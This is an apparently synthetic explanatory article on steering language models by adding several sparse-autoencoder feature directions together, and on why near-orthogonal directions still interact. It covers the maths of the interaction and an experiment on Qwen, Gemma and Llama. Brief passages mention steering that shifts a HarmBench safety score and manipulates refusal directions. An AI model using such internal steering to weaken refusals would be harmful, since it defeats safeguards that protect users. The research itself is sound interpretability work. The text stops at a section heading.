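# Steering a language model with several sparse-autoencoder features at once: why near-orthogonal directions can do damage together that none does alone

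## Background: features, decoder directions and steering

Steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without retraining it. The directions used for steering often come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a language or a kind of coding mistake, and adding one of them to the activity often makes that thing appear in the text. The method comes from interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work.

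### The residual stream and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream, a description that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers, the vector has 2,048 entries. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, a vector a researcher adds at layer 20 reaches every later layer.

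Much of interpretability rests on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the concept is present to the degree that the activity extends along that direction. If the directions had to be exactly perpendicular, a space of 2,048 dimensions could hold only 2,048 separate concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition.

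Storing more features than there are dimensions causes interference, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines as a non-zero inner product between two feature directions. Activity along one direction then also registers faintly along the other. A network can tolerate this when its concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because few are then present together and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out the faint noise. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. If too many features are present at once for the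 arrangement, their interference adds up and several different combinations could have produced the same vector. These were tiny networks on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real ones.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE tries to recover the stored directions from the activity. It has two parts. The encoder takes the residual stream vector h and computes one number for each entry in the dictionary, the activation:

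aᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·h + dᵢ)

Here uᵢ and dᵢ are a learned vector and a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder holds one vector wᵢ per entry, its decoder direction, and rebuilds the activity as a weighted sum:

h = b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ + e

The term b is a constant, and e is the error, meaning whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. A feature is a dictionary entry together with its activation. For convenience, the formulas below give every w a length of one and rescale its activation to compensate.

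Training rewards both a small error and few non-zero activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) uses a penalty that grows with the activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, a design known as TopK. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs from the Qwen developers, also uses TopK. Its dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B have about 32,000 entries, sixteen for every dimension of the stream, and only 50 or 100 are active at each token.

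The reconstruction error is substantial. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in its activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activity with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Steering by addition avoids this loss because it keeps all of h, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, and adds a vector to it.

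In the two years since those results, SAEs have become standard tools. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists open collections for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with an SAE for every layer. *Qwen-Scope* uses its features to steer, to compare benchmarks by the features they activate, to classify toxic text and write safety data, and to provide training signals that discourage faults such as endless repetition. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers found a strongly active Chinese-language feature, suppressed it, and got an English answer. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that SAE features steer substantially better than an earlier benchmark had reported, provided that researchers use labelled datasets to label the features, but still somewhat less well than simply prompting the model.

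### Labels, and steering as a test of them

Training an SAE yields thousands of numbered features without names. To name one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a person or another language model what those passages have in common. Some also score the description, as in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), where a second language model has to predict the feature's activations on example texts from the description alone. Labels of this kind best describe a feature's strongest activations. The best-known label is probably "Golden Gate Bridge", from Templeton and colleagues. Nearly all of that feature's strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also included references to similar bridges and other monuments.

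The label also describes only which texts make the feature active. Steering is the usual way to check what the model does with the feature. When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also steered a feature that was active on errors in code. Raising it on correct code made the model invent an error message. Forcing it far below zero on faulty code made the model give the output that the code would have produced without the bug. These are good tests because the labels came from reading passages, and the predictions based on them held under intervention.

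However, a visible change is weaker evidence than it looks, because a big enough push in almost any direction changes something. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT with 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to the peak activations of real features. At each layer, between 20 and 36 of the 50 had an effect consistent enough to pass the same filter as the real features. But 69% to 85% of the random effects were hard to characterise across different kinds of prompt, compared with 21% to 26% for real features, so the test does separate the two groups by how coherent their effects are.

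### Adding, clamping and removing

The basic steering operation is a single addition:

h′ = h + c·w

The steering coefficient c is a signed number. A positive c amplifies the feature and a negative c suppresses it. To steer with several features jointly, one adds the sum of their unit directions with a common coefficient:

h′ = h + c·(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) use this form in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, in the experiment on three small models that supplies most of the direct evidence on joint steering. They add the vector at every token position, in both the prompt and the generated text, while other studies add it only at the last position. When the directions are nearly orthogonal, their sum is longer than any one of them, so the same c adds a longer vector.

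The size of a coefficient is meaningful only relative to the length of h. At the layer that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer in Qwen3-1.7B, the average length of h over the prompt is about 1,577, so a coefficient of 500 is roughly a third of that length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding length is about 35, so a coefficient of 10 is a similar fraction.

People use "steering", "suppressing" and "turning off" loosely for quite different operations. Clamping sets a feature to a chosen value v, whatever its activation a was, by adding (v − a)·w. Removing a feature, or ablating it, subtracts its current contribution, a·w. Adding applies a fixed multiple of w regardless of a. The table shows the multiple of w that remains after each operation, in a text where the feature is active at 10 and in one where it is inactive.

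| Operation | Vector added to h | Multiple of w afterwards, if a = 10 | Multiple of w afterwards, if a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add with c = −500 | −500·w | −490 | −500 |
| Clamp to 5 | (5 − a)·w | 5 | 5 |
| Remove | −a·w | 0 | 0 |

If a feature's activation is 10, subtracting 10 switches it off. Subtracting 500 takes it to −490, which is 49 times as far from zero in the opposite direction. These figures are realistic. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment, the average activation of the top-ranked Qwen feature was about 12 higher on introspective answers with its typical vocabulary than on practical ones like recipes, and they steered it with coefficients as large as 1,000 in either direction.

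The right-hand column matters most for what follows. If a feature is inactive while the model writes a recipe, removing it changes nothing, but suppressing it by subtracting 500 times its direction still moves the activity by 500. So if suppression damages the recipe, that alone doesn't show that the model needed the feature to write it.

Steering strongly backwards along a feature's decoder direction may bring out a concept with a quite different label, rather than the absence or opposite of the original concept. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that an ordinary SAE has no negative activations, so it needs two dictionary entries for a concept with two poles, one for each direction. Danilov and colleagues found that some features made the prose more vivid when amplified but brought out the model's AI-assistant persona when suppressed.

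In the table's middle row, clamping the feature to the same value pushes it down in one text and up in the other. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose addition to avoid these changes of sign. Clamping to a very large negative value, however, is nearly the same as subtracting a fixed vector, because the feature's own activation is tiny compared with the clamped value.

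There are two ways to remove a feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) sets the feature's activation to zero and keeps the SAE's error term, as in the table. Directional ablation, which *AbsTopK* also describes, deletes the whole component of h along w, including any part that comes from other features whose directions slightly overlap with w.

Removing a feature is a cleaner test than steering of whether the model needs that feature in a given context. Danilov and colleagues decided against it because removing a single feature rarely changed even behaviour that they knew it was tied to. An SAE often splits one concept over several features, and the model can pick up the same information at other tokens. Steering works despite this redundancy, but it puts the model into states that it does not reach on its own.

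### Near-orthogonality and off-target damage

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree. For vectors of length one, it is their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for opposite ones. Near-orthogonal means a cosine close to zero, with no fixed cutoff. In the Gemma feature set that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer jointly, every cosine is below 0.02 in size, so every angle is within about one degree of a right angle. In their Qwen set the largest cosine is 0.24, an angle of 76 degrees, so the term is slightly loose there.

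To test whether steering affects only its intended subject, researchers need control prompts, which are prompts unrelated to that subject. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer with features for philosophy and talk about being an AI, so they use requests for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and the steps for changing a flat tyre. Off-target damage is a loss of quality on control prompts or in unrelated abilities.

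Off-target damage can also show up in benchmark scores. In *AbsTopK*, steering Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 with a standard SAE raised its score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 19.0 to 69.5, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 52.2 to 48.8. That 3.4-point drop is off-target damage. Duan measures a related effect inside the model, called collateral spread, by counting how many other features at a later layer shift by more than a set amount, relative to the size of the effect on the model's output. Collateral spread may be a sign of off-target damage but doesn't measure it, because many features can shift without making the text worse.

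Near-orthogonal directions look like separate controls, and a model steered with one of them often still writes a readable recipe. The puzzle is why steering with several at once can make the same recipe incoherent.

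## What orthogonal directions guarantee and what they do not

### The length of a joint push

The size of a joint push depends on how long the sum of its unit directions is. The squared length of a vector is its inner product with itself. Multiplying out the sum of k unit directions gives a 1 for each direction and twice the cosine for each pair:

‖w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ‖² = k + 2 × (sum of the pairwise cosines)

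The square root of this is the sum-norm. For the three Qwen features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer together, the pairwise cosines are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, which sum to 0.328. The sum-norm is therefore √(3 + 2 × 0.328), or about 1.91. Their three Gemma directions are almost exactly orthogonal, so their sum-norm is 1.72, close to √3.

A coefficient of 500 therefore adds a vector of length 500 when it multiplies one of the Qwen directions, and about 955 when it multiplies the sum of all three. The first is about a third of the residual stream's average length, and the second is 61%. If joint steering does more damage than single steering at the same coefficient, part of the reason may be that the added vector is nearly twice as long. Dividing the joint coefficient by 1.91 would equalise the lengths, but each feature would then get only 262 instead of 500, so no joint coefficient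 can match single steering in both total length and strength per feature.

The problem grows with the number of features. The sum of sixteen perpendicular unit vectors has a norm of 4, and the sum of fifty has a norm of about 7. Small positive cosines increase the norm quickly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of features. If the average cosine between pairs is 0.1, the sum of fifty unit vectors has a norm of about 17.

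### What a right angle guarantees

The inner product h·w₂ is a linear reading of how far the activity h extends along w₂. Steering along another direction w₁ changes this reading as follows:

(h + c·w₁)·w₂ = h·w₂ + c·(w₁·w₂)

If the two directions are orthogonal, the last term is zero and the reading along w₂ stays the same, however large c is. This guarantee is exact, but it covers only a linear reading at the layer and token position where the push is added.

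Near-orthogonal directions guarantee less than orthogonal ones, because steering along one moves the reading along another by the coefficient times their cosine. With a cosine of 0.236, a coefficient of −500 moves the other reading by −118. Even a cosine of −0.018 moves it by 9, about three-quarters of the top-ranked feature's natural gap between introspective and practical answers. These shifts add when several features are steered together. The Qwen feature for wonder and the cosmos has positive cosines with both of the others, so steering all three with the same coefficient moves its reading by 1.35 times that coefficient.

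The guarantee also does not cover later layers. The next layer computes an output from the steered vector and adds it to the stream, and that output may well have a component along w₂. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect with orthogonal directions that control whether a model refuses a request. Intervening on one direction changed how strongly the network represented the other.

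### When separate effects add up

Let g be any number that measures the output, such as the log-probability of the right next word or a score for the quality of a recipe. Write g(neither) for its value without steering, g(i) and g(j) for its values when steering with one feature, and g(both) for its value when steering with the two together. The pairwise interaction is

interaction = g(both) − g(i) − g(j) + g(neither)

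It is zero when the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, use the same difference for features whose contributions they keep or remove, and they prove when it must vanish. The condition is that everything between the steered layer and the measured number is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of h. In that case g(h) = α + v·h for some constant α and vector v, and for a push of size c along each direction the four terms are:

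- g(both) = α + v·h + c·(v·wᵢ) + c·(v·wⱼ)
- g(i) = α + v·h + c·(v·wᵢ)
- g(j) = α + v·h + c·(v·wⱼ)
- g(neither) = α + v·h

In an affine model, taking the output with both directions added, subtracting the outputs with each added alone, and adding back the unsteered output leaves zero. The proof does not use the angle between wᵢ and wⱼ, so even two nearly parallel directions would have additive effects.

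Transformers are not affine, because attention and the feed-forward layers are nonlinear. Normalisation also divides the whole residual stream by its length, so pushing along one direction shrinks the rest of the stream. Ma and colleagues found some interaction in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour they tested, though it was often small.

For a small push, a second-order Taylor expansion shows what the interaction depends on. The constant and first-order terms cancel, as in the affine case, and so do the terms that involve only one of the directions. What remains is

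interaction ≈ c² · wᵢᵀ H wⱼ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of g, its curvature. The factor wᵢᵀ H wⱼ describes how much the slope of g along one direction changes as h moves along the other. It would be proportional to the cosine only if g curved equally in every direction and had no mixed terms, and there is no reason to expect that of a language model.

Simple examples show that the cosine can be misleading. If g = x·y, pushing a distance c along the x axis and the y axis produces an interaction of c², even though the directions are exactly orthogonal. If g = x² − y², the directions (1, ½) and (½, 1) have a cosine of 0.8, but pushing along both produces no interaction.

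Erramilli (2026) derives the same curvature term in *Mechanistic Tomography* and warns that if two components have no first-order effect, gradients and small tests of one component at a time will find nothing, even when the two have a strong effect together. When the coefficients are small, halving both halves the separate first-order effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter, so a test at low strength can make features look more independent than they are at full strength.

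A joint push 61% as long as the stream is large enough that the curvature at the starting point may be a poor guide to its effect. For a smooth g, the exact interaction is the integral of the mixed second derivative over the rectangle that the two pushes span, so curvature anywhere in the rectangle contributes, including where neither single push goes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar method, *Integrated Hessians*, which adds up mixed second derivatives along paths between two inputs.

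### Two toy cases

Suppose two inputs, a and b, lie on perpendicular axes and both equal 1. An intervention can remove either one by setting it to zero. The table shows the output of three simple functions after each intervention.

| Output g | Neither removed | Only a removed | Only b removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
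| a × b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The geometry is identical in all three rows, and only the function applied to the inputs differs. With min(1, a + b), either input is enough on its own, so removing one does nothing and removing both destroys the output. This damage is superadditive, meaning that the joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses. With a × b, the output requires both inputs, so removing either one destroys it and removing the other does no further damage. The separate losses add up to 2 but the joint loss is only 1, so the damage is subadditive. Because g measures quality, superadditive damage has a negative interaction and subadditive damage has a positive one.

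The min(1, a + b) case also shows that local tests can miss an interaction. At a = b = 1 the function is flat, so its slope and curvature are both zero. The interaction comes entirely from the kink at a + b = 1, which only a large enough intervention crosses. With three inputs, testing pairs can miss the interaction too. If the function is min(1, a + b + d) and all three inputs are 1, removing any two leaves the output at 1, and only removing all three brings it to 0.

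This resembles the puzzle of the recipe that survives each suppression alone but fails under all of them together, except that the toy case removes inputs, while steering can push them far below zero. Subtracting 50 from a would leave a + b at −48, and the output would collapse even though b is intact. b can serve as a backup here only if whatever reads the inputs treats a large negative a as zero, as a ReLU does. A model might do this for some features and not for others.

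Papers use "redundancy" for different patterns, which causes confusion here. In ordinary speech it means having a spare, as in min(1, a + b). *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses it in this sense and predicts that damage to redundant parts will have little effect. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, do have such spares. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed eleven heads that help GPT-2-small pick the right name to complete a sentence. The model's preference for the right name fell by 1.30 when all eleven were removed together, while the drops from removing each one alone added up to only 0.67, because some of the heads act as backups for the others.

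*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) defines redundancy as a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does the same in a study of a particle-physics model, where removing two heads separately does 2.244 of damage and removing them together does 0.732. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses the same definition for SAE features. A joint effect below the sum can arise when two parts carry the same information, but it can also arise when the output is a product, a × b, and neither input can replace the other. Such an effect therefore does not show that the parts can replace each other.

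### Overlap with the rest of the dictionary

Two directions can be exactly orthogonal to each other and still overlap thousands of other features, and in a large dictionary such overlap is unavoidable. If n unit vectors share a space of d dimensions, the matrix of their cosines has n ones on its diagonal and at most d non-zero eigenvalues, so its squared entries must add up to at least n²/d. The Qwen dictionary has sixteen features per dimension, so for the average feature the squared cosines with all the others must total at least 15. Spread over about 32,000 features, this total gives a typical cosine magnitude of at least 0.02. Steering with a coefficient of 500 then shifts the reading along a typical unrelated feature by about 11.

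Joint steering can also concentrate these shifts in a single feature. A fourth feature that points along the sum of three mutually orthogonal steering directions would have a cosine of about 0.58 with each. Steering with one of the three would move its reading by 0.58 times the coefficient, and steering with all three at the same strength would move it by 1.73 times the coefficient. Checking the cosines within the steered set would miss this, because the overlap is with a feature outside it.

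Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether a feature's overlap with its neighbours affects steering. For features related to refusing harmful requests, they measured the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points, and compared it with the feature's crowding, defined as its average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. More crowded features tended to need smaller coefficients. At layer 20 the rank correlation was −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B. The correlation disappeared at the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted whether a feature could produce the ten-point increase, but not the size of the coefficient it needed.

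Khan and colleagues propose that steering one feature also activates its neighbours, which help when they serve the same behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation. Neighbours with unrelated functions could plausibly damage unrelated tasks in the same way, but the study did not measure off-target effects.

Sparsity limits how much of this overlap takes effect in ordinary use. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two features as a product of three quantities:

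effective interference = (cosine of the decoder directions) × (how often both are active) × (average product of their activations when both are)

Researchers trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and tracked the overlap between features during training. Geometric overlap across the dictionary rose, while effective interference fell from its peak. Training had separated the features that tend to be active together and let the rest overlap.

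Steering can override this arrangement because it adds each direction whether or not the feature is active. Pairs of features that almost never occur together in ordinary text can then both be strongly present. This is an inference from the formula; Costa and Tolooshams did not test it. They measure how features combine in the SAE's reconstruction, and they caution that a large interference term does not by itself imply harm to the model's behaviour.

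### Reading and writing use different vectors

The cosines so far compare decoder directions with each other, but an SAE detects feature i with a separate encoder vector uᵢ. Adding c·wⱼ changes the encoder's score for feature i by c·(uᵢ·wⱼ), while adding c·wᵢ changes the score for feature j by c·(uⱼ·wᵢ), and these changes need not be equal. Suppose the decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the encoder vectors are (1, ½) and (0, 1). Steering with the second feature then raises the score of the first by half the coefficient, while steering with the first leaves the score of the second unchanged. Neither effect can be calculated from the cosine between the decoder directions, which is zero.

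The decoder cosine can overstate cross-talk as well as miss it. When Costa and Tolooshams let the encoder and decoder learn separate vectors, features that were often and strongly active together tended to have positively aligned decoder directions, but their encoder-decoder products stayed close to zero.

In additive steering, however, the SAE is not part of the model's computation. The encoder's scores determine what a researcher sees when running the SAE on the steered activity, but the later layers apply their own weights to the stream, and those weights need not match either set of SAE vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a more general version of this point. A vector used to read a property and a vector used to change it are both lists of d numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. If every activity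 vector h becomes Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a reading vector w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. Treating the two as the same kind of object requires choosing an inner product.

### Which inner product?

The cosines in the steering experiments use the ordinary inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training does not single out this inner product at the output end of the model. There the model gives each token y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the model's final vector and γ(y) is the token's output vector. Replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, keeps the products λ·γ(y) and therefore the probabilities the same, but it can change the angles between vectors. For example, the matrix A that leaves (1,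 0) where it is and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns a right angle into one of 45 degrees without changing the model's outputs.

Park and colleagues therefore propose choosing the inner product by what the directions mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of all causally separable concepts orthogonal. Assuming that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn evenly from the vocabulary, they arrive at a family of candidates and choose the simplest:

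⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

Here x and y are directions in the space of output vectors, and Cov(γ) is the covariance of those vectors over the vocabulary. For steering vectors, which are in the space of λ, the same inner product becomes xᵀ Cov(γ) y.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests its causal inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly orthogonal, with larger values among related concepts such as pairs of languages. A steering vector for gender built from this inner product made "queen" more likely relative to "king" after a phrase like "Long live the", without changing the relative likelihood of "king" and "King".

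The significance of this orthogonality is disputed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* examined this work and a follow-up, and found the reported orthogonality almost everywhere, including where it should not occur. According to Yao and colleagues' summary of the critique, this is partly because random directions in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and because rescaling by the covariance can produce near-orthogonality by itself. The ordinary inner product isn't arbitrary in practice, however. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal under that inner product, even though the training objective does not require it.

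The final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, also connects the choice of inner product to the curvature argument. A token's log-probability is λ·γ(y), which is linear and contributes no interaction, minus a normalising term. For two small pushes of size c, the normalising term contributes an interaction of −c² · wᵢᵀ Cov(γ) wⱼ, where the covariance weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it. This has the same form as the causal inner product for steering vectors, except that the weights change with every prediction, so two pushes that do not interact at one word may interact at the next.

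Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that no flat geometry fits this last step, and they show how steering can go wrong when one is assumed. They gave Gemma-3-4B an unfinished sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and" and tried to steer the next verb into the third person. Adding a probe vector directly to the final representation moved probability towards unrelated words such as "to" along the way. A correction based on the softmax's geometry moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains".

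These results concern the vectors that feed directly into the softmax. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add their vectors at layer 20 of Qwen's 28, so the remaining layers, rather than a single softmax, determine which vectors interact. Neither the ordinary cosine nor the causal inner product has been proven to measure independence there.

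## The main experiment: three features steered together in three models

Small chat models tend to answer open questions about themselves in a narrow vocabulary. Asked "What's a question that fascinates you?", Qwen3-1.7B often writes about consciousness and reality, Gemma-2-2B writes that a language model lacks human feelings, and Llama-3.1-8B writes about science and the capabilities of AI. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for the SAE features behind this pattern. They steered each model with one feature and then with several at once, and checked how this affected everyday tasks such as writing a recipe. The figures below come from the revised version of their May 2026 study, except for one comparison with the first version.

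### Choosing the features

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave each model twenty introspective and twenty practical prompts, and generated 100 answers per prompt for Qwen and Gemma and 50 for Llama. For each model, they then listed nouns that were common in the introspective answers and almost absent from the practical ones. Qwen's eight nouns were experience, consciousness, philosophy, existence, reality, meaning, understanding and emotion. At least one of them appeared in 82% of Qwen's introspective answers and 0.3% of its practical ones. The figures for the other models' lists were 98% and 5% for Gemma, and 75% and 1% for Llama.

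This vocabulary divides the answers into three groups. Group A holds the introspective answers that use it, group B the introspective answers that don't, and group C the practical answers. The researchers ran the answers back through the model and its SAE, averaged each feature's activation within each group, and gave feature i the score

sᵢ = ½ · [z(A − B)ᵢ + z(A − C)ᵢ]

Here A, B and C are the lists of average activations in the three groups, and z expresses each difference in standard deviations from the mean over all features. A feature scores highly if it is much more active in group A than in the other two. In Gemma, group B contained only 47 answers, so half of each Gemma score depends on a small sample.

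The three features steered together in Qwen were the top-ranked feature, F-phil (labelled "philosophy of mind"), F-disc ("AI self-disclaimer") and F-wonder ("wonder/cosmos"). Across 500 random resamples of the answers, F-phil stayed first or second, while F-disc ranged from about 8th to 17th and F-wonder from 3rd to 22nd. The three Gemma features, numbered 3997, 13700 and 11444, ranked first, sixth and eleventh. All three concern disclaimers and comparisons with humans, and their directions are closer to orthogonal than those of the Qwen set.

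The labels are only rough guides. F-disc got its label because it activates most strongly on answers with phrases such as "as an AI". But when the researchers gave the four answers that activated it most strongly to two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7, both runs described the feature as introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers.

The SAEs also differ in how well they fit the models. The Qwen and Gemma SAEs were trained on the activity of the base models, before further training turned those models into chat assistants. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained its Llama SAE on the activity of the chat model itself, using a large collection of chatbot conversations.

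| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the top-ranked feature | philosophy of mind | disclaimers and comparison with humans | AI capabilities, encyclopaedic style |
| SAE learned from | base model | base model | chat model |
| Dictionary size | about 32,000 | about 16,000 | about 65,000 |
| Layer steered | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Average stream length over the prompt | 1,577 | 772 | 35 |
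| Coefficients for single features | −1000 to 1000 | −400 to 400 | −10 to 10 |

Steering with the top-ranked feature changes the introspective answers. Suppressing F-phil at −1000 cut the share of Qwen's introspective answers that used the typical vocabulary from 93% to 9%. The share fell from 100% to 17% in Gemma at −400, and from 97% to 40% in Llama at −10.

Features chosen by this score are much less active on recipes than on introspective answers, and many of the top Qwen features are almost inactive on recipes. Suppressing these features on a recipe therefore mostly pushes them far below zero instead of switching them off.

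### Six prompts and a scale for the coefficients

All the joint runs use the same six prompts. Three are the control prompts about soup, a car engine and a flat tyre. The other three are introspective and ask for a question that fascinates the model, a subject it enjoys thinking about and a topic it wishes it understood better. For Qwen and Gemma, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sampled twelve outputs per prompt at each joint coefficient, or 36 control and 36 introspective outputs.

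They scaled the coefficients to the average length of the residual stream over the prompt. For Qwen, this understates the relative size of the pushes, because the stream's average length over the generated text is only about 840. A coefficient of 500 therefore adds a vector about 60% as long as the stream, and the joint push of 955 is longer than the stream.

The average vector length over the prompt also seems unrepresentative of most tokens. Subtracting 500 along F-phil left an average cosine of 0.85 between the steered and unsteered streams, an angle of about 32 degrees. A perpendicular push of 500 would turn a vector of the average length, 1,577, by only 18 degrees, while a turn of 32 degrees implies a length of about 800. The first token is a likely cause, since one very large token can double the average over a short prompt. *Qwen-Scope* reports extremely large activations in Qwen3-1.7B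 and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text, and excludes them from SAE training.

### Scoring the damage

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen score damage with several automatic measures, and much of their revision is an audit of where these go wrong.

The degeneration detector flags an output if it is shorter than 20 characters, contains the same word at least six times in a row, or contains the same character at least 21 times in a row. It misses text that keeps repeating the same phrases. Amplifying the three Qwen features together at +500 cut the proportion of distinct words in the control outputs to about a third of normal, but the detector flagged none of them.

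To catch such cases, they added the diversity ratio, which is the share of distinct words in the steered outputs divided by the same share in unsteered outputs on the same prompts. A ratio of 1 means the steered outputs are as varied as the unsteered ones. The ratio can also miss damage, because a string of invented codes counts as varied vocabulary. Under joint suppression at −1000, the ratio was 0.95 even though the detector marked 31% of the outputs as degenerate.

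They also count an output as intact if no five-word sequence repeats and at least 60% of its words are distinct. Recipes and instructions can easily fail this test because their lists often repeat phrases. With F-phil alone at +500, control outputs had a diversity ratio of 0.92, but only 16% counted as intact. The ratio is therefore better for comparing different kinds of prompt.

A third detector looks for placeholder text. It flags an output that contains at least two capital-letter codes in brackets, such as "(CCL)", or a number after the letters "Vc.". These patterns fit Qwen's broken recipes so closely that the detector probably misses most other nonsense, including Gemma's. Harmless abbreviations such as "fiscal year (FY)" can also set it off.

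The last measure is how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model. The researchers feed the text back through the model without steering and compute the average negative log-likelihood per token:

NLL = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the output. A low score means the text is easy for the unsteered model to predict. The table gives this score and the degeneration rate for the three Qwen features steered together. The "philosophy words" columns give the share of outputs that contain at least one of the words "consciousness", "reality", "existence" or "philosophy".

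| Joint coefficient | Philosophy words, introspective prompts | Philosophy words, control prompts | Degenerate outputs | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1500 | 0% | 0% | 51.4% | 3.29 |
| −1000 | 0% | 0% | 30.6% | 1.04 |
| −500 | 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 1.41 |
| 0 | 75.0% | 2.8% | 0% | 0.32 |
| +500 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 0% | 1.84 |
| +1000 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 100% | 1.33 |

Although the outputs at +1000 are all degenerate, they score better on likelihood than those at +500 because a loop is easy to predict once it has started.

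A separate screen of single features shows how misleading this can be. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen with each of its 50 top-ranked features, producing 12,000 outputs, to find features that change the style of the text while leaving it coherent. Their rule, fixed in advance, required a clean result from the degeneration detector and an NLL close to normal.

The rule selected one feature, 21165, whose amplified outputs were strings of words separated by commas, such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". The detector found nothing because no word occurred twice in a row, and the NLL was 0.41, compared with a normal 0.33. The same rule rejected F-disc at +500, which replaces the usual AI disclaimers with a contemplative voice, because its NLL was 6.8 times normal.

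F-disc's outputs should clearly rank above the comma strings, although F-disc is not a clean example of a change of style. Its diversity ratio at +500 is 0.46, and only a minority of its outputs are fully coherent. Likelihood under the unsteered model ranks them the other way because it measures how unexpected a text is, and a real change of style is also unexpected.

### Joint suppression in Qwen

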